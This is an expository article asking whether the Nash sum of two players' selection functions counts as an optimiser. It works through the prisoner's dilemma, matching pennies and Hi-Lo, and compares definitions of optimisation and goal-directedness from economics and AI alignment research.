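# Whether the Nash equilibrium of a game between optimisers is itself an optimiser

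## The question and the games used to test it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose, such as which side of the road a driver picks or what price a firm sets when its rival is setting one too. Its standard prediction for these situations is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by switching alone. John Nash defined it in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950).

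In the textbook account, every participant in a game is an optimiser, choosing whichever of its options is best for it. Two optimisers in a game also form a larger system, which takes games as input and produces joint choices. The question is whether that larger system is an optimiser too. It might seem to be one, because the pair responds to each game in a regular way, much as a single optimiser responds to its problems. But the pair can also settle on a result that both members like less than another available result, which seems odd for an optimiser.

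### Options, best responses and equilibrium

*Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) defines a game by each player's set of choices and payoff function. Much of the literature calls these choices "strategies". A profile is a list of choices, one for each player. Each player's payoff function assigns a number to every profile, and higher numbers are better for that player. The players choose simultaneously, meaning that nobody sees anyone else's choice before making their own.

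To find an equilibrium, start from some profile and look at one player. Hold everyone else's option fixed. What remains is an ordinary one-person problem, since each of this player's options now leads to a definite payoff. An option with the highest payoff in that problem is a best response to what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's option is a best response to the rest. For two players with payoff functions u₁ and u₂, the profile (a, b) is an equilibrium when

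- u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every option a′ of player 1, and
- u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every option b′ of player 2.

The inequalities are weak, so an equilibrium can include a player who could switch strategies without gain or loss. They compare each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so there is no need to decide whether a 2 for one player is worth more than a 2 for another.

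Nash defined an equilibrium as a profile that "counters" itself. One profile counters another if each player's option in the first is a best response to what the others do in the second.

### Three small games

In the tables below, player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

The **prisoner's dilemma** has two players who can each cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the traditional story they are prisoners in separate cells, and defecting means betraying the other.

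| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defection is the best response either way, and the same holds for player 2, so (D, D) is the only equilibrium. Both players get 1 there, although both would get 2 at (C, C). Neither can gain by switching to cooperation alone, because that would lower their payoff from 1 to 0. Even at (C, C), either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Hedges, who uses the same payoffs, calls the game a simple model of a breakdown of trust or cooperation.

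In **matching pennies**, each player shows one side of a coin, heads (H) or tails (T). Player 1 wins if the sides match and player 2 wins if they differ.

| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **T** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In each of the four profiles, the loser would have won by turning over its own coin while the other player's stayed the same, so none of them is an equilibrium.

**Hi-Lo** is a game of pure common interest. The players want to pick the same thing, and both would rather that it were A.

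| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria in this game. (B, B) is one because a player who switches from B alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. The definition of equilibrium tests each profile only against changes by one player at a time, so it does not favour (A, A) over (B, B), even though most people find it obvious that two sensible players would choose A.

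Hi-Lo also shows why an equilibrium is a property of the players' choices together, since each player can choose an option that belongs to some equilibrium without the pair of choices being one. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. Hi-Lo is not solvable in this sense, because combining player 1's choice in (A, A) with player 2's choice in (B, B) gives (A, B), which is not an equilibrium and leaves both players with nothing.

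### Mixed strategies

Matching pennies has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Nash defines a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's original options (its "pure" strategies). The payoff from a profile of mixed strategies is the expected payoff. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Player 1 then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above one half, player 1's best response is to show heads for certain. Player 2 would then want to show tails for certain, which contradicts the assumption about q. The same reasoning rules out q below one half, so q must be ½. Similarly, player 1 must show heads half the time. Both players then expect 0, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Randomising also gives Hi-Lo a third equilibrium, in which each player picks A with probability ⅓. This makes the other player indifferent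 between A and B, and both expect ⅔, less than in either pure equilibrium.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. His proof uses a rule that adjusts any profile of mixed strategies by shifting each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would beat its current mixture. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. At such a profile, no pure strategy beats any player's current mixture, so the profile is an equilibrium. With pure strategies, only the order of a player's payoffs matters, but with mixed strategies the distances between them also matter because they affect expected payoffs. Below, "equilibrium" means an equilibrium in pure strategies unless mixing is mentioned.

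### What "the equilibrium" can mean

Game theorists use "the equilibrium" to mean a strategy profile, a map or a process, and the answer depends heavily on which one the question is about.

A profile such as (D, D) is only a pair of options, so it does not optimise anything. Similarly, the number 7 gives the highest value of the function −(x − 7)², but it is the output of a maximiser rather than a maximiser itself. An optimiser has to be able to handle more than one problem, as a maximiser does when it returns a different number for a different function.

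The map handles more than one problem, since it takes any game and returns the set of that game's equilibria. It returns {(D, D)} for the prisoner's dilemma, {(A, A), (B, B)} for Hi-Lo, and the empty set for matching pennies. Economists call a map from games to sets of profiles a solution concept. Whether the set may be empty depends on convention and on what counts as an option. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) allows empty sets. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) uses mixed strategies throughout, so by Nash's theorem the map is total, meaning that it returns at least one profile for every finite game.

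Crescenzi's paper also gives a reason to take seriously the idea that the map resembles a chooser. Crescenzi treats a solution concept as the choices of an imaginary impartial selector, who looks at each game and picks out some profiles, and identifies four principles that would lead the selector to pick exactly the Nash equilibria. Two of them assume that the players are mildly rational. The selector must pick any profile in which every player uses an option that is best whatever the others do, and deleting an option that is always strictly worse than some remaining one must change nothing. The other two come from the theory of individual choice, where they are conditions for one person's choices to be consistent. One says that a profile picked in a large game must still be picked if some of the other options are removed. In Hi-Lo, for example, (B, B) remains an equilibrium after both players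 lose option A. The other says that a profile picked in each of two games must be picked in the game that merges them, where each player has its options from both. Nash equilibrium satisfies this because any option a player might switch to comes from one of the two smaller games, and in that game switching to it does not benefit the player.

Unlike a shopper, who can face any collection of goods, the selector faces only full grids, in which every option of player 1 is paired with every option of player 2. No game therefore offers a menu of only (C, C) and (D, D). That menu would remove the prisoner's dilemma, because both players prefer (C, C) to (D, D).

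The process is whatever leads the players to a profile, such as learning, bargaining, trial and error, or evolution. Suppose the players take turns switching to a best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reach (D, D) after at most one switch each. In Hi-Lo, starting from (A, B), they end at (B, B) if player 1 moves first and at (A, A) if player 2 does, so the process reaches one equilibrium, whereas the map returns both. In matching pennies, they cycle forever through (H, H), (H, T), (T, T) and (T, H).

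A better process might avoid such cycles. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) answers the common informal defence of Nash equilibrium, that the players will get there eventually, by proving that for some games no process in a broad class converges to the equilibria. How much this rules out depends on what "converges" means. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) sets out several candidate definitions. The simplest requires play to settle at some equilibrium from every starting point. A stricter one also assigns a number to every state of play and requires that number to fall over time whenever play is not at an equilibrium. Steadily reducing a number in this way comes close to what people ordinarily mean by optimising. According to the later paper, the 2022 theorem concerns the most restrictive definition and relies on a particular game with three options for each player.

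### Properties that survive combination

Whether the map is an optimiser when each player is one is a question about closure. A property is closed under an operation if the result has the property whenever all the inputs have it. Evenness is closed under addition, because the sum of two even numbers is always even. Oddness is not, because 3 and 5 are odd but their sum, 8, is even. Oddness is closed under multiplication, though, as in 3 × 5 = 15. Closure therefore depends on the operation as well as the property, so it cannot be determined by examining the inputs alone.

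Combining decision-makers, rather than numbers, means putting them into one game and collecting the equilibria. A property of decision-makers is closed under combination if the pair has it whenever both players do. Proving closure requires an argument that covers all games and all players with the property, but a single counterexample disproves it, so a game as small as the three above can be enough.

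### Where the question comes from

Hedges wanted a program that would compute equilibria of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva had already worked out a method for games in which players move one after another. It treats a long game as a chain of single decision-makers and describes each by a selection function, a rule that takes any decision problem (a function from the agent's options to outcomes) and returns what the agent would choose. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, two players move at once in every round, and the method allows only one decision-maker at each step. Hedges therefore defined an operation, the "sum" of selection functions, that combines the two players' rules into a single rule whose options are profiles and whose choices are the equilibria. The method could then treat a whole round as one decision-maker's move. For a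 single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the program returned only (D, D).

Cleo Nardo, in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, made this into a claim about optimisers. The post belongs to a series, written during a mentoring programme for AI alignment research, that tries to rebuild game theory without assuming that agents maximise anything. Nardo defines an optimiser as any rule that takes a decision problem and returns a set of options, and writes that when two such rules are combined in Hedges's way, "the nash equilibria between optimisers is itself an optimiser". A game for the two players is a decision problem for the pair, a profile is one of the pair's options, and a profile is optimal for the pair exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium between the players.

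One reader asked whether this was pretty trivial. Nardo agreed that the mathematics was, but said the observation was interesting because it gives a reason to define optimisers this broadly. Under several more familiar definitions, such as one that gives each optimiser a utility function, the combination of two optimisers would not be an optimiser.

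## What it takes to be an optimiser

Nardo's broad definition of an optimiser is one of several that economists and AI researchers use. Under some definitions, an optimiser is a rule for choosing, and under others it is a physical process or a particular kind of algorithm. The conditions for a pair of players to count as an optimiser therefore differ between definitions.

### A rule from problems to options

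Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, write X for an agent's set of options and R for the set of possible outcomes. A decision problem is then a function from X to R, and a selection function is any function of the type

(X → R) → P(X),

where P(X) is the collection of all subsets of X. Nothing in this definition, which is also Nardo's definition of an optimiser, requires the returned options to be good ones.

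The table below applies five selection functions to two problems with numerical payoffs. The options are a, b, c and d, and the column headings give their payoffs in that order.

| Rule | Payoffs 1, 4, 6, 9 | Payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax: the highest payoff | {d} | {a} |
| Argmin: the lowest payoff | {a} | {d} |
| Satisficing: any payoff of at least 4 | {b, c, d} | none |
| Quantiliser: the top half of the options | {c, d} | {a, b} |
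| Constant choice: always b | {b} | {b} |

Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough. This version returns nothing when every payoff falls short, so it is not total. A satisficer that accepts anything at least as good as some fixed option is total, since the fixed option is always acceptable. The quantiliser comes from Jessica Taylor. Her original version returns a probability for each option rather than a set of options, so it is not a selection function.

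The outcomes do not have to be numbers. Hedges and colleagues discuss a voter who only wants to have voted for the winner. Suppose candidate A will win whichever way this voter votes. Both votes then lead to the same outcome, but the voter finds only a vote for A acceptable, so the voter's selection function is not closed. A utility function over election results could not describe this voter, because it would assign both votes the same utility.

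Scott Garrabrant has called a similar type, (X → R) → X, the type signature of agency. A rule of this type returns exactly one option for every problem. This fits a player who always breaks ties the same way, but it fits a pair of players poorly, because Hi-Lo has two pure equilibria and matching pennies has none.

For a pair of players, the options are strategy profiles and the outcomes are pairs of payoffs. The pair meets the definition if the profiles it might settle on depend only on the game. The map from each game to its Nash equilibria satisfies this condition, but so does a map that returns the profiles with the lowest total payoff. The definition is also hard to refute. A choice outside the returned set would rule out a particular selection function, but one that returns every option in every problem fits any behaviour.

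### A maximiser of preferences

Economists usually use a stricter definition, under which an agent maximises preferences if, in every problem, it accepts exactly the options whose outcomes are highest on a single ranking. The ranking must be complete, so that it compares any two outcomes, and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. This is a special case of a selection function, in which the outcomes the agent accepts depend only on which outcomes are available, not on which option leads to which outcome.

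In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the idea to choices under risk. Their axioms are about preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. In a common modern form there are four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
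- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a gamble between L and some third lottery is at least as good as the same gamble with M in place of L.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One such function gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent finds any outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble, so a 70% chance means a utility of 0.7. By independence, replacing every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble leaves the lottery exactly as good to the agent. The lottery then reduces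 to a single probability of getting the best outcome, which is its expected utility.

The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, infers an agent's preferences from its choices. Suppose an agent accepts at least one outcome from every finite menu. Suppose also that its choices are consistent, meaning that if it ever accepts x when y is available, then whenever it accepts y from a menu containing x, it accepts x too. Rank x at least as high as y if the agent accepts x from a menu of just x and y. This ranking is complete because the agent always accepts something. To see that it is transitive, suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, and offer all three. If the agent accepts z, consistency means it also accepts y, and if it accepts y, it also accepts x. It therefore accepts x from the full menu, so by consistency it also accepts x from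 a menu of just x and z.

Someone who picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple has no consistent ranking of the fruits. An agent that always chooses option b over option a, whatever they lead to, has no consistent ranking of outcomes either. Choosing only b when b leads to a good outcome and a to a bad one implies that the agent ranks good above bad, but it still chooses only b when the outcomes are swapped, which implies the reverse.

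This argument assumes a fixed description of the outcomes. If "having chosen b" can itself be an outcome, the agent simply prefers that outcome. *Defining optimization* notes that a utility function of this kind exists for any sequence of choices, but does not treat this as a serious problem for definitions of optimisation. Even so, calling something a preference maximiser is informative only if the outcomes are specified before looking at the choices.

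For two players, the natural outcomes to rank are pairs of payoffs. To be an optimiser, the two players together would need one ranking under which the equilibria of every game are exactly the profiles with the highest-ranked payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that ranking would have to put the payoffs from mutual defection, (1, 1), above those from mutual cooperation, (2, 2), even though both players prefer (2, 2).

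### A system that returns to its target

Rankings and selection functions leave out how a system arrives at its choice. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from the physical process instead. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

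One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. With Flint's step size of 0.001, a guess of 1 becomes 1.004 after one step and settles near 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, it usually still reaches 1.414. The basin is smaller than Flint's, which includes every number the computer can represent. A guess of −1 ends near −1.414, and a guess of 100 makes the estimate grow without limit.

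A ball in a valley and a tree are also optimising systems. The tree keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a push puts it in a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. Flint does not require a system to have one part that optimises and another that is optimised, and argues that a tree has no such division. The definition is therefore a natural one to try on two players with no central decision-maker.

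To be an optimiser, the pair of players would have to reach a small set of strategy profiles from many starting profiles and return there after a disturbance. Players who take turns switching to a best response do this in the prisoner's dilemma but not in matching pennies, where they cycle through every profile they could have started from. Whether players who learn converge depends on both the game and how they learn.

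A map from games to equilibria has no starting states, so the definition does not apply to it. Nor does it apply to some things that people would ordinarily call optimisers. For example, a program that finds the top of a curve by solving a single equation does not pass through a series of guesses that someone could disturb.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) looks at the improbability of the result rather than at how robustly the system reaches it. The measure needs a preference ordering and a way of counting the possible outcomes. Divide the number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one by the total number, and call this fraction f. The optimisation power in bits is then

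log₂(1/f).

Opening a lock with 1,000 combinations, only one of which works, takes about 10 bits. In Hi-Lo, (A, A) is the best of four profiles for both players, so reaching it takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two of the four profiles are at least as good as (B, B), so reaching (B, B) takes 1 bit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium's score depends on how the profiles are ordered. For player 1, three of the four profiles are at least as good as the equilibrium (D, D), so it scores log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. If the profiles are ordered by total payoff, (D, D) is the worst and scores 0. The measure requires an ordering as an input, so it can't be used to determine which ordering belongs to the pair of players.

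Counting the profiles equally also assumes that each would be equally likely without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this assumption explicit by including a default distribution over outcomes, which could describe what happens if the agent does nothing. If each player would pick A 90% of the time without trying, they would reach (A, A) 81% of the time, so reaching it would count as only 0.3 bits of optimisation.

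Yudkowsky adds that describing something as an optimiser is justified only if doing so improves predictions. There is no need to attribute a preference for heads to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description that predicts just as well.

### A search against an objective

Daniel Filan objected to defining a system as an optimiser of a quantity whenever the quantity is higher than it would be without the system. By that definition, a bottle cap is an optimiser, since more water stays in the bottle with the cap on than off. A person's liver would also be an optimiser of their bank balance, because people without working livers earn less.

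In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan gives an example of the opposite kind. Someone playing the board game Go chooses each move to try to win. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and will take over if they vanish or begin to play badly. Removing the player would make their side more likely to win, yet the player is clearly not optimising for a loss. One reader replied that if the goal is really for that side to win, failing to let Shin play is a failure of optimisation. But the player does not know Shin is there, so the reader is judging the player's reasoning by a fact the player could not have used.

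Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, avoid these cases by defining an optimiser by how it works inside. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective, and if that objective is explicitly represented within the system. A planning program qualifies because it compares plans and picks one that scores well. So does the algorithm that trains a neural network, since it searches for parameter values that improve the network's performance. The trained network may or may not be an optimiser, and an image classifier usually is not, even if it is very accurate. The bottle cap is not one either, because its designer did the searching.

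Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system uses from the objective its behaviour appears to maximise. They point out that everything has an objective of the second kind, if only a trivial one. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximises a function that equals 1 when it behaves as it actually does and 0 otherwise. They assume that internal search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

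Under this definition, two systems can return the same equilibria even though only one of them is an optimiser. A program that goes through every profile of a game, counts how many players could gain by switching, and keeps the profiles where the count is zero is an optimiser, because it searches profiles using an explicit score. Two people who each compare their own options using their own payoffs are running two searches, neither of them over profiles. To qualify as a single optimiser, the pair would need a way to score profiles, such as an agreed procedure for comparing them.

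### A system that would adapt to different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions had different effects. A firm sets its price to make a profit and would set a different one if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

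Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the intended side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change tries to go left.

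To state this formally, Kenton and colleagues use a causal model, which describes how each variable depends on others. For each variable they add a second one, its mechanism, which sets how that dependence works. The mouse's mechanism is its rule for choosing a direction. A variable is a decision aimed at some payoff if its mechanism passes two tests:

- It responds to changes in how the payoff works, even after an experimenter has cut the payoff off from everything it affects.
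- It stops responding once the experimenter cuts the decision off from everything it affects.

The first test separates a payoff that matters in itself from one that is only a means to something else. The second checks whether the response happens because of what the decision can achieve.

The method requires changes the system can find out about, and it is guaranteed to give the right answer only under further assumptions. One of these is that every agent already plays a best response in every situation, so the method assumes equilibrium play rather than testing for it.

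The formal procedure treats the players in a prisoner's dilemma as two agents, although the definition, applied informally, seems to count the pair as one. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 3 to 1, (C, C) becomes an equilibrium alongside (D, D), so the joint choices the pair might make depend on the effects of its actions. The formal procedure, however, assigns decisions to the same agent when a chain of shared payoffs connects them. The test for player 1 holds everyone else's rule fixed, including player 2's, so changing player 2's payoff gives player 1 no reason to act differently, and the two decisions remain unconnected. If both players' decisions instead responded to one shared payoff variable, as in a version of Hi-Lo where a single prize goes to the team, the procedure would assign them to one agent.

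### Degrees of goal-directedness

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale instead. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to something makes sense when it helps to predict its behaviour. Given a utility function, the paper considers a family of noisy maximisers, which choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0 the choice is random, and a larger β puts more probability on the best options. A system's goal-directedness is how much better the most accurate member of this family predicts its behaviour than random guessing does. The measure of accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability given to what the system actually did.

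Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns probability 0.8 to that direction, so the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left scores 0, because no theory about wanting cheese predicts its movements better than chance. If the utility function rewards being on the left, the same mouse scores 0.69.

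The parameter β can also be negative, so a system that reliably gets the worst result scores as highly as one that reliably gets the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the utility function is total payoff, a pair that always plays (D, D) gets the maximum score for two binary choices, 1.39, because (D, D) is the only profile with the lowest total. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an adjustment that would make the score negative in such cases, but leave it out for simplicity.

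*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. The score is 0 for random performance, 1 for full use of capabilities, and negative for worse-than-random performance. An agent that measures blocks badly can therefore be fully goal-directed at building towers if it builds as well as its measuring allows.

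In the prisoner's dilemma, random play gives an average total payoff of 3, mutual cooperation gives 4 and mutual defection gives 2. If the pair is capable of mutual cooperation, mutual defection therefore scores (2 − 3)/(4 − 3) = −1. Each player scores 1 when judged on its own payoff, because defecting is the best it can do against a defector. Two fully goal-directed players can thus form a pair with a negative score. However, the pair may not be capable of mutual cooperation if the players have no way of making a binding agreement.

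*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that any such number is an objective property of a system. It argues that the measure from MacDermott and colleagues gives counterintuitive results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others, and concludes that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. The always-left mouse's scores are consistent with this view, since they depend entirely on which utility function the observer tries. If the observer fixed the candidate utility functions in advance, the measure would still distinguish systems that fit them from systems that do not.

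### A thermostat and a printed card

The definitions disagree even about very simple systems. One example is a thermostat that turns a heater on when the room is below 20°C and off when it is above. Another is a constant choice, such as a card printed with the word "cooperate" that someone hands in for every game.

| Definition | Thermostat | Printed card |
|---|---|---|
| Selection function | Yes | Yes |
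| Preference maximiser | No, if the problems include a reversed heater | No |
| Returns to a target | Yes, together with the heater and room | No |
| Internal search | No | No |
| Would adapt to different effects | Only together with its designers | Only together with its author |

At any given temperature, the thermostat makes a constant choice too. In a cold room it turns the heater on, whatever effect the heater has. With an ordinary heater, its behaviour fits a preference for temperatures close to 20°C. With a reversed heater that cools the room, the thermostat would make a cold room colder, and no single ranking of temperatures fits its behaviour in both cases.

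The thermostat does well on Flint's definition because the room returns to about 20°C after someone opens a window and closes it again. The card does worse, because if someone crosses out the word on it, the word stays crossed out. Neither system searches for anything, and the thermostat only compares a reading with a fixed number.

According to Kenton and colleagues, an existing thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it would not adapt to a reversed heater. But the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would be reversed. Likewise, the card and the process that created it are together an agent if the card's author would have printed "defect" for a different game.

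Two players who have settled on (D, D) and no longer look at the payoffs are in the same position as the card, and only the process that led them there could count as adaptive. If they would reconsider whenever the payoffs changed, they are still adaptive, although the formal test would still count them as two agents.

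## Combining two decision-makers who choose at the same time

Under the broadest definition, a pair of players is an optimiser if some rule takes any game and returns the profiles the pair might choose. One can build such a rule from the players' selection functions without assuming that either player maximises anything.

### Building the pair's rule

Suppose player 1 chooses from a set X and player 2 from a set Y. A game k assigns an outcome k(x, y) to every profile (x, y). Let ε be player 1's selection function and δ player 2's. To find out whether the pair accepts a particular profile (x, y):

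1. Hold player 2's option at y. Each option x′ of player 1 now leads to a single outcome, k(x′, y), so player 1 faces an ordinary decision problem.
2. Apply ε to that problem and check whether x is among the options it returns.
3. Hold player 1's option at x instead. Player 2 now faces a decision problem in which each option y′ leads to k(x, y′). Apply δ to it and check whether y is among the options it returns.
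4. Accept (x, y) if it passes both checks.

Repeating this for every profile gives the Nash sum of ε and δ. In symbols, Hedges defines it as

(ε ⊕ δ)(k) = {(x, y) : x ∈ ε(x′ ↦ k(x′, y)) and y ∈ δ(y′ ↦ k(x, y′))},

where x′ ↦ k(x′, y) means the function that takes x′ to k(x′, y). An earlier paper, *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013), had already extended Escardó and Oliva's theory from players who move in turn to players who move at once.

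Both players respond to the same outcome, but they can care about different parts of it. In a game with payoffs, the outcome is a pair of numbers, and each maximiser uses only its own number. The two checks are then the two inequalities in the definition of Nash equilibrium, so the sum of two maximisers returns exactly the Nash equilibria.

If R is the set of outcomes, ε has the type (X → R) → P(X) and δ has the type (Y → R) → P(Y). Their sum takes a function from X × Y to R and returns a set of profiles, so its type is

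(X × Y → R) → P(X × Y).

The sum has the type of a selection function whose options are profiles, so the pair is an optimiser. For two maximisers in matching pennies, the sum returns the empty set, which the definition allows.

### The prisoner's dilemma by hand

The table below shows the checks for two maximisers in the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists what the player would get from C and from D if the other player's option stays the same.

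| Profile | Player 1's check | Player 2's check | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | C pays 2, D pays 3: fails | C pays 2, D pays 3: fails | No |
| (C, D) | C pays 0, D pays 1: fails | C pays 2, D pays 3: passes | No |
| (D, C) | C pays 2, D pays 3: passes | C pays 0, D pays 1: fails | No |
| (D, D) | C pays 0, D pays 1: passes | C pays 0, D pays 1: passes | Yes |

Player 1 could instead be a satisficer that accepts any option at least as good as cooperating. Nardo calls the fixed option in such a rule the anchor point. Player 1 then accepts both C and D whatever player 2 does, because defecting always gives it a higher payoff than cooperating. Player 2 is still a maximiser and accepts only D. The pair's rule therefore returns {(C, D), (D, D)}. In (C, D), the satisficer gets 0 and the maximiser gets 3.

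The result depends on the kind of satisficer. If the anchor is D, player 1 accepts only D, and (D, D) is again the only result. If player 1 wants a payoff of at least 2, neither option gives that much against a defector, so the pair's rule returns nothing.

Nardo's post begins by asking whether a satisficer would cooperate with a quantiliser in the prisoner's dilemma. A satisficer anchored at C might cooperate, but a quantiliser that accepts the top half of its options would not, because its only acceptable option is D.

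### Larger groups

To combine three players, add the first two and then add the third, whose selection function is γ. The group accepts (x, y, z) if the pair accepts (x, y) while z stays fixed, and γ accepts z while x and y stay fixed. The pair's condition splits into one for each member: ε must accept x given y and z, and δ must accept y given x and z. That makes three conditions, one for each player. Adding the last two players first gives the same three, so the Nash sum is associative:

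(ε ⊕ δ) ⊕ γ = ε ⊕ (δ ⊕ γ).

It is also commutative, because swapping the players changes only the order in which a profile lists their options.

The same rule works for any number of players. A group accepts a profile if every member's option is acceptable to that member, given what everyone else does. For a group of one, this rule is the member's own selection function. A group with no members has only one profile, the empty list, and accepts it because there is no member whose option could be unacceptable. Adding this empty group to another group doesn't change which profiles the other group accepts.

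Two players do not start choosing as a team when they become part of a larger group. In Hi-Lo, two maximisers still accept (B, B) if a third player joins without affecting their payoffs, even though both would gain by moving to A together.

The rule also covers groups of voters who, like the one described earlier, want only to have voted for the winner. Suppose three such voters choose between candidates A and B by majority. If all three vote for A, no single voter can change the result, so each accepts only a vote for A. The group therefore accepts (A, A, A), and for the same reason it accepts (B, B, B). It rejects (A, A, B) because the third voter backed the loser and would rather have voted for A, even though A would have won either way.

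Hedges and colleagues compare this test, which checks for acceptable options, with one based on quantifiers, which return acceptable outcomes. The profile (A, A, B) passes the test on outcomes. A wins however the third voter votes, so that voter has to find the result acceptable. Hedges and colleagues prove that every profile that passes the test on options also passes the test on outcomes, but that the reverse sometimes fails. According to *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015), the two tests agree when the selection functions are closed, and otherwise the test on options is the appropriate one. The voting example supports this, since the test on outcomes accepts a profile in which one voter regrets their choice.

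### Players who accept near-best options

A maximiser rejects any option even slightly worse than the best. A more tolerant player accepts every option within some slack s of the best. The Nash sum of two such players returns the profiles from which neither can gain more than s by switching alone. Economists call these epsilon-equilibria, after the letter they use for the slack. That epsilon is unrelated to the selection function ε above.

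In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating. With a slack below 1, the players therefore accept only (D, D), but with a slack of 1 they accept all four profiles. If only player 1 has a slack of 1, the result is {(C, D), (D, D)}, the same as for the satisficer anchored at C.

Hedges needed this kind of tolerance for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma because a player's total payoff is an infinite string of digits, and no program could finish checking that two such strings are equal. Hedges's program therefore compares payoffs only up to a small margin of error.

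*A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) extends approximation to players who are not maximisers. "Close to the best" may be the wrong standard for these players, so Ghani defines approximation by varying the payoffs. An option is acceptable to within s if the player's selection function would accept it under some set of payoffs that each differ from the originals by at most s.

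For a maximiser, this amounts to a slack of 2s. If an option falls 2s short of the best, raising its payoff by s and lowering all the others by s makes it tie for best. If it falls further short, no change of that size is enough.

Ghani's main result for simultaneous games is that approximating the pair's rule gives the same profiles as approximating each player's rule and then combining them. This holds for players with finitely many options, among others. One direction of the proof is simple because a small change to the game changes each player's decision problem only slightly.

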